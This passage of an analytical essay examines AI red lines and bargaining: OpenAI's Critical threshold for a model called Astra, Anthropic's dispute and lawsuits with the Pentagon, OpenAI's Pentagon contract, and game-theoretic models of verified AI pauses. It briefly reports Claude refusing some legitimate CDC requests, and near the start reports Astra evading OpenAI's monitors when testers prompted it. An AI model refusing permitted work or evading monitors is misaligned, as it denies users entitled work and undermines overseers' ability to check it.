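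However, OpenAI set the red line, decided when Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough. It had left the Critical standard to be specified later, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the safeguards with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

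The published line still gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to. In July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked the company whether it disputed that its models were Critical, and within six weeks it designated a model as Critical. Without a published line, he would first have had to argue about where the threshold should be.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, yet two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition. OpenAI has good reasons to revise a document that it mostly wrote before such models existed. But the advantage of drawing the line in 2023 was that nobody knew which models it would hold back, and OpenAI will now know this about each new wording.

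## Red lines against a government that can punish: Anthropic and the Pentagon

OpenAI set its Critical threshold to govern its own conduct, whereas Anthropic drew two red lines against a customer that could punish it, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's talks with the department. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

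American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations, but the terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

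That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from a general rule. Between December and early March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei traded drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

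### What each side was defending

The Pentagon argued that elected officials and commanders answer for how the country fights, so a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

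Michael also worried about how exceptions would work in practice. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation depends on its approval. Letting the Pentagon's own lawyers grant emergency exceptions and inform Anthropic afterwards might have caused less alarm, but it would also have weakened the limits.

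Michael also claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, but the evidence was against him. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government later retreated to arguing that the company could tamper with a future version before delivery.

A model can also refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Such refusals are a better reason for doubt than sabotage, but the concern applies to any model trained to refuse dangerous requests, whatever its supplier's contract permits.

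In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave separate reasons for the two limits. He thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

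The two limits therefore allowed for different deals. The parties could have agreed to lift the limit on weapons once a model tested at an agreed standard of reliability. No test would have resolved the objection to surveillance. Addressing that objection would have required a new law or a stricter contract.

*Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to give up only things it did not want. They still disagreed about who would decide doubtful cases, such as whether searching a purchased database counts as mass surveillance. Both sides treated that question as a matter of principle, which is harder to compromise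 on than a sum of money.

### The ultimatum

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from other agencies and from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat the company as a security risk while also treating its product as essential to security.

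The Pentagon also proposed new contract language as a compromise. Anthropic said the proposal came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", O'Brien reported. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he called the decision final.

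Yet the talks continued. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, supported by a memo in which Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the published contract language begins by allowing use for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to permit.

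| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful uses, with stated limits |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
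| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, plus OpenAI's own cloud service, filters and staff |

The weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban weapons that select their own targets, so a fully autonomous weapon could comply with the clause. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But in the excerpt it published, only the weapons directive has a version date.

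OpenAI and the Pentagon made the wording on surveillance stricter after the first announcement. On 2 March they added a ban on intentionally monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was the example Amodei had given. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. These were substantial gains, but a ban on intentional surveillance does not cover another risk Anthropic had warned about, that an AI system might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

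OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards than on the wording. It runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keeps control of the filters, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device. That may be true of a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle take directions from a distant model. The filters and staff are therefore more important protections than keeping the models in the cloud.

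A leaked internal memo attributed to Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because his company had just lost the business.

The deal was partly an integrative solution, in which each side got what it valued most, and partly a concession by OpenAI. The Pentagon got its principle in the contract, and OpenAI got practical control over how its models run. OpenAI can change the filters on a working service, which gives it more power over military use than Anthropic ever had, since Anthropic could do nothing after delivery. If the Pentagon had mainly feared interruption, it should have preferred Anthropic's arrangement, so it seems to have cared more about not letting a supplier's rule override the law. On weapons, OpenAI gave up in writing what Anthropic would not, and has to rely on its safeguards instead.

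Anthropic might not have gotten the same deal by offering technical safeguards. OpenAI signed just as the Pentagon was punishing a competitor, when officials had a strong reason to show that they could work with an AI company. The two companies also differed in their politics. In a leaked memo, Amodei blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. With only one dispute to study, we can't separate the effects of timing, politics and contract design.

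### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" them.

On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the first law, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic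 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had operated under the usage limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and the first mention of a supply chain risk came after the dispute reached the press. She thought Michael's "very close" email was hard to reconcile with his memo.

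The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority did not require proof of malice, only that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence later versions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticized Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, dissented.

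The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic for what it said, while the D.C. majority thought he was responding to the failure of the contract talks. The majority's view is more worrying for other AI companies. A company can avoid retaliation for public criticism by keeping quiet, but if the government can exclude it for refusing a contract term, keeping its red lines private won't protect it.

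On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

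### Why both sides could refuse

Anthropic had a good outside option as long as the Pentagon only cancelled the contract, because the company could afford to lose $200 million over two years. The designation was meant to make refusal far more expensive. Anthropic told the court it estimated that, if all the restrictions stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

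Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic valued its two limits at $1 billion, counting its convictions and the trust of its staff and customers. Losing a $200 million contract would not make it give them up. But if the designation would cost it another $4 billion, and *p* is the chance that the designation takes full effect, the expected cost of refusing is 0.2 + 4*p* billion dollars. Anthropic should then refuse only if *p* is below 20%. Since it did refuse, either it valued its limits very highly or it expected the courts to weaken the punishment.

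It had some reason to expect that, because Hegseth had threatened more than the law allowed. The first statute let him exclude Anthropic from certain sensitive military systems, but it did not let him stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the formal letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A party facing a threat should find out how much of it the other side has the power to carry out.

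If talks failed, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, which all had military contracts, though replacing Claude would take months. Suppose Claude was worth 100 to the Pentagon without limits and 95 with them, while the best rival was worth 90. If only this contract mattered, the Pentagon should accept Anthropic's terms. But if three other suppliers would then demand limits that each reduced the value to the Pentagon by 5, accepting would leave it with 80, and it should switch to the rival. Fear of setting a precedent can explain why the Pentagon fought over uses it said it did not want.

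Workers at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". If every capable supplier had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had nobody to switch to. OpenAI said that it shared both of Anthropic's red lines, opposed the designation, and asked the government to offer all labs the same terms. But by signing with the Pentagon, OpenAI gave it an alternative that made Anthropic easier to drop.

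Hegseth's boycott also hurt the government's own suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts and might have to rebuild products that used Claude. Accepting that harm in order to hurt Anthropic can look zero-sum, but the government might equally have accepted it to warn other companies. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Michael's emails also fit the second explanation better, because they show him still negotiating a contract with Anthropic, and an official who wanted it to lose regardless of what the Pentagon gained would not have done that.

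### What going public changed

Both sides had more room to compromise in private talks than in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance, and newspapers began to report on the dispute. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". By the time Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", he could not have accepted the Pentagon's terms without appearing to put a contract above his conscience. After Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", a compromise would have embarrassed him too.

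Publicity helped Anthropic in other ways. Employees of its rivals, lawmakers from both parties and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI work, expressed support or criticized the Pentagon's approach. Shanahan called the red lines "reasonable". Speaking out also gave Anthropic a First Amendment claim, which won in San Francisco. But in his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the reasons for the designation.

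If Anthropic had refused more quietly, the parties might have been able to finish the draft that Michael thought was nearly done, but the Pentagon might also have been able to drop Anthropic without anybody noticing. The parties could have tried to keep the text private while each described it differently to its own public. OpenAI's contract was easy to present this way because officials could point to "all lawful purposes" and the company could point to its red lines.

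### What the red lines cost and preserved

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed this figure, and it is hard to check because the worst measures were in force for only a month before Lin blocked them. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its survival doesn't show that the punishment was mild, since the court had protected it from the boycott for most of the year and a smaller company might not have lasted long enough to win.

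The Pentagon lost something too. After the talks collapsed, it used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on it. In November Michael said that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

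Anthropic never signed a contract permitting mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and other companies now know that a lab may accept heavy losses rather than sign one. The refusal gave the public only limited protection, because the Pentagon could buy other models. Whether the military uses AI for either purpose now depends on its own policies and on how well suppliers such as OpenAI enforce their terms. Amodei had argued that the law was behind the technology, and a contract with one supplier could not fix that.

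## Why a deal both sides want can still fail, and how much checking it needs

When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, the company could sue. A government that makes an AI agreement with a rival government has no court to turn to, so before signing it has to judge whether the rival will still want to keep the agreement in a few years. If it thinks the rival won't, the two may fail to sign an agreement that would benefit both, which is called a commitment problem.

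### Misjudged strength and stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. One possible answer is that they misjudge each other's strength. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both are certain they would win, both value war at $80, and no division gives each that much. With these costs, a peaceful division exists unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

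The two states could correct such a mistake by comparing what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide a weakness or a secret weapon. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect in Berlin. A government bargaining over AI could likewise exaggerate or hide how good its models are, so its rival would have no reason to believe what it said.

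A deal may also fail because the thing in dispute can't be divided. For example, only one country can be the first to build an AI system that outperforms people at everything. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could explain a war in principle, but thought states could usually trade other things to make up for the loss. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 40 to each, while tossing a coin for the prize is worth 50. Both prefer the coin toss, but it fails as a deal because the loser would get nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting, so neither side can credibly promise to accept losing.

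Fearon concluded that only two explanations of war hold up if governments are rational: private information they have reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI and describes commitment problems as more important.

The distinction matters to a negotiator because better information can make a commitment problem worse. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler. Similarly, if inspectors prove that a rival is about to overtake the leader in AI, the leader may become more eager to act while it still can.

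### When one side is about to get stronger

Suppose two states, A and B, compete for something worth 100 in each of two periods. A has a 0.8 chance of winning a fight now, but only a 0.3 chance later. The winner keeps everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and B can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30.

B would like to give A enough to prevent a fight, but the most it can hand over now is the whole 100. In the second period B could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and A will get at most 40. Peace is worth at most 100 + 40 = 140 to A, less than the 150 it expects from fighting.

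| | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fights now | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| The best peace A can count on | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| A deal both would prefer to fighting now | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The deal in the last row requires B to give A 100 now and 60 later. B prefers this to an immediate war. But in the second period, B would get 40 by keeping the deal and 60 by fighting, so it would break its promise. A can see this in advance, so it attacks. This happens even though neither side has lied or misjudged anything, and B would give up its freedom to break the promise if it could.

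Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts by more than peace would save. Here the amount B can get by fighting rises by 30, from 30 to 60, while peace saves only the 20 the two sides would spend on a war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, or if each side spent 15 on fighting, A could do as well in peace as in war.

B can also solve the problem by immediately giving A something else it owns. If that asset is worth 15 to both sides, A can count on 155 and B on 45. A does not need to trust B's later conduct, because it already has the asset. Or B could agree to stop getting stronger. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.8, B could expect only 10 from fighting later, so A could count on up to 190 from peace.

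A country that leads in AI and expects to lose its lead is in A's position. "Fighting" might mean sabotaging the rival's data centres, cutting off its chips, or racing to use the lead before it disappears. The leader gains little from the rival's promise to behave well after it catches up, but could gain a lot from a limit on how fast it catches up. The trailing country can also be in A's position if it fears that the leader will soon be too far ahead for anyone to stop.

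Some concessions create the problem by making the other side stronger. Powell gives the example of the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, since whoever holds high ground can fight from it the next time. Advanced chips are similar. If a government sells them to a rival in return for a promise about safety, it helps the rival build models that the rival will still have if it later breaks the promise.

Powell also describes a separate reason for war. A state that must spend heavily on deterrence every year to protect what it has may think one attempt to remove the threat would be cheaper. A leader whose bill for data centres keeps growing could reason the same way.

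### Checks that give away secrets

A freeze helps A only if A can tell that B has stopped. Inspectors could find out, but what they see may also help A in a fight against B. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because checks strong enough to prove compliance can threaten the security of the state that accepts them. In the test ban talks, Nikita Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was.

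Suppose an agreement is worth 15 to state B, and state A will sign only if inspections would catch at least 60% of breaches. If inspections that thorough also exposed secrets worth 20 to B, B would lose more than it gained by signing, and A would reject weaker inspections, so there would be no agreement. A method that caught as many breaches but exposed secrets worth only 5 would let both sign.

Inspecting data centres can give a rival sensitive information. Inspectors who count the chips also learn where they are and how well the building is guarded, and all of this would help someone plan an attack. If they look at what the chips are computing, they may learn how the other country trains its models. Satellite images and electricity records reveal less, but they are also weaker evidence that a country is complying.

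Access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is riskier still, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A single inspection may also not be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that someone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. A country that wants to prove its models won't help with certain attacks would therefore have to show that nobody had altered them since the last inspection. It would also have to show that it had no other powerful models hidden, which might require tracking large numbers of chips across the country.

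Some researchers hope the chips themselves can provide the proof. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small extra processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. In principle, it could confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed limit without showing inspectors the model.

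Both sides would have to trust the processor. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so China might refuse an American design even if Chinese experts found nothing wrong with it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or every device could contain a processor from each bloc and shut down if their outputs differed.

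Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose, among other checks, that inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 63%. With 100 the chance is about 10%, and with one it is 0.1%. Sampling therefore protects better against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

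The proposal would reduce the loss of secrets but not end it, because Aarne and Petrie also want an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. A rival would still learn where these were, but not what the chips were computing. Governments would also have to track the many powerful chips already made without the extra processor. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

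### How much checking deters cheating

Checks need to find a breach within the response window, which is the time the other side has to discover the breach and respond before it becomes decisive. In 1989 an American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having time to take countermeasures.

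Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this problem for a pause in AI development. His November 2026 working paper partly responds to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause.

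In Gan's game, a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or keep advancing. Each country values its survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4, and they share control equally unless one advances secretly and isn't caught. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

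| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country is better off advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each. With monitoring, a country that discovers the other's secret advance in time can restart its own programme, and it would want to, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

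A country considering a secret advance compares the 2.5 it would get from pausing with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught. The gamble stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the response window is 12 months, monitoring reaches that threshold if it uncovers a secret programme after 31 months on average. This seemingly lax standard is enough because the country would lose 1.5 if caught, about twice the 0.7 it would gain by succeeding.

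The countries also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each and racing 1.0, so neither will spend more than 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring at that level would uncover a secret programme after 18 months on average, which is enough to give a 32% chance of discovery within 6.9 months. If the response window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the 1.5 they gain by cooperating.

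Deterring a rational rival takes less monitoring than preventing a breakout. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, a government would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even with a 12-month window. If that government doubted that its rival calculated as carefully as the countries in Gan's model, it would be right to fear the agreement.

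### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. About four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and those ideas run out as the gap closes.

During the pause, both countries' models stay as they are, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The leader can appear to be just as far ahead as it was on the first day but have much less time to react.

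| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up, in months | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls because a shorter window requires more monitoring. After month 18.9, the payoff is below the 1.0 that each country could get by racing, so neither would agree to the pause, even though monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24.

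Gan then changes one assumption at a time. If the agreement also requires both countries to do the same, verifiable amount of safety research, cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. The extra research makes pausing safer, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

Halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last without breaking down until month 31.8, after which the game no longer applies. The pause in the example is due to end at month 36, so a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from ever starting, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months and have only 12.

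Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond to a breach. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering one, cooperation ends at month 10.9. It ends at the same point if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Slower growth would have the opposite effect, so an agreement that limited new chips as well as new models would last longer.

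### Countries that are nearly equal

An agreement is harder to start when the follower is closer to the leader. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement can start at the original price. At half that price, one could start because the countries would need a window of only about 3.4 months.

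If the countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so whether they can cooperate, and for how long, depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan finds that no agreement is possible if six months' progress is enough. If a decisive lead takes nine months' progress, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12 months' progress, until month 12.4.

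Unequal prospects in a race can also shorten an agreement. If the leader could expect 55% of the control from a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat, so cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60%, it would end at month 2.9. The follower needs the most monitoring and is also the least willing to pay for it.

These results put the United States in an awkward position. Its chip controls limit China's computing power, which in Gan's model gives the United States longer to react. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. But China is unlikely to see chip controls as a step towards an agreement. Better security at American labs would slow the spread of secrets and provoke China less.

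### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, so the exact number of months that cooperation lasts in his examples means little. His finding that a pause in new models becomes harder to police while computing power keeps growing is more credible, because it follows from almost any choice of numbers. Even so, Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in his main example, which is a good reason to ask its supporters how they would sustain it.

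The game also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes its frozen models. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower's cheating would not be decisive, and the leader would have less to fear than in the game.

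The results depend heavily on the assumed risks. Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if they complete the 36-month pause. With these figures in the game, a leader that caught the follower cheating early on would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. When Gan uses a much milder scenario, the countries gain so little from cooperation that they will barely pay for monitoring, and cooperation ends almost immediately.

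Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country will race if it expects the other to. The model therefore shows when cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Gan also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. False alarms could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping, while the hope of renewing it might give them a reason to comply.

His monitoring costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn. If the loss of secrets raised these costs by about three-quarters, no agreement could start in the main example. An agreement might therefore depend on chip-based guarantees, even if they caught no more cheating than ordinary inspections.

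In Gan's game, each country counts only its own payoff. In a rough extension of the game, each country also subtracts *k* times the other's payoff, as a party that cares about relative gains would. Breaking out becomes more attractive because it hurts the rival, and no agreement can start if *k* is above about 0.22. Halving the cost of monitoring raises that limit to about 0.57. An agreement with even a moderately zero-sum counterparty therefore needs much cheaper or faster checks than Gan's main example assumes.

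This is a working paper by a single author, Gan. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of it himself. Basing the length of a treaty on his figures would be unwise until other researchers have tested them.

### How the stronger side can show restraint

The weaker side cannot learn from checks on a pause what the stronger side would do with a decisive lead. Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider the case where the United States is the stronger side. Other governments might fear that it would use powerful AI to destroy their independence, and might attack first even if that fear was mistaken. In the two-period example, these governments are A, whose best chance is now, and the United States is B.

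Washington could promise not to threaten any country's survival, but Patell and Guest see two difficulties. AI might make the United States so rich and powerful that penalties which look severe today would no longer matter to it. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and great power can change the people who hold it.

A public promise might not constrain a president much, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they gained from the breach. Other countries could also do little to hold the president to the promise if the United States no longer needed their cooperation.

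A government cannot prove that it is restrained by spending money in advance, although a lab can use such spending to show that it cares about testing. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained government, with no wish to dominate anyone, would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government that expected to gain 100 from domination would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore make any payment that the restrained one would.

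A better option is a deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. But the deposit would have to be worth more than domination, which may be impossible, and a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back by force.

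The United States could also try to make it impossible to abuse its lead. It could build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, but developers cannot yet make refusals reliable. A system that refused to design weapons might still contribute to research that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. The United States could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, but both sides would have a reason to learn how to fool the sensors, and rivals would worry about the rest of the American arsenal.

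Less ambitious measures are available sooner. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, and close the gaps that let a president keep covert operations from most of its members. Patell and Guest think that any one of these steps would probably be inadequate, but that several together might be enough.

American measures to reassure a rival might be enough, because the rival does not need to be certain that it is safe. Suppose a country rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of a preventive war that would remove the danger at 30. It would attack only if it put the risk of losing its independence above 30%. If it sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and an 80% chance that the United States would then abuse that advantage, the risk is 40%, and the country attacks. If American measures reduce the 80% to 50%, the risk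 is 25%, and the country does not attack, even though it still sees an even chance of abuse.

One objection is that Washington would be giving something away to its enemies. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win.

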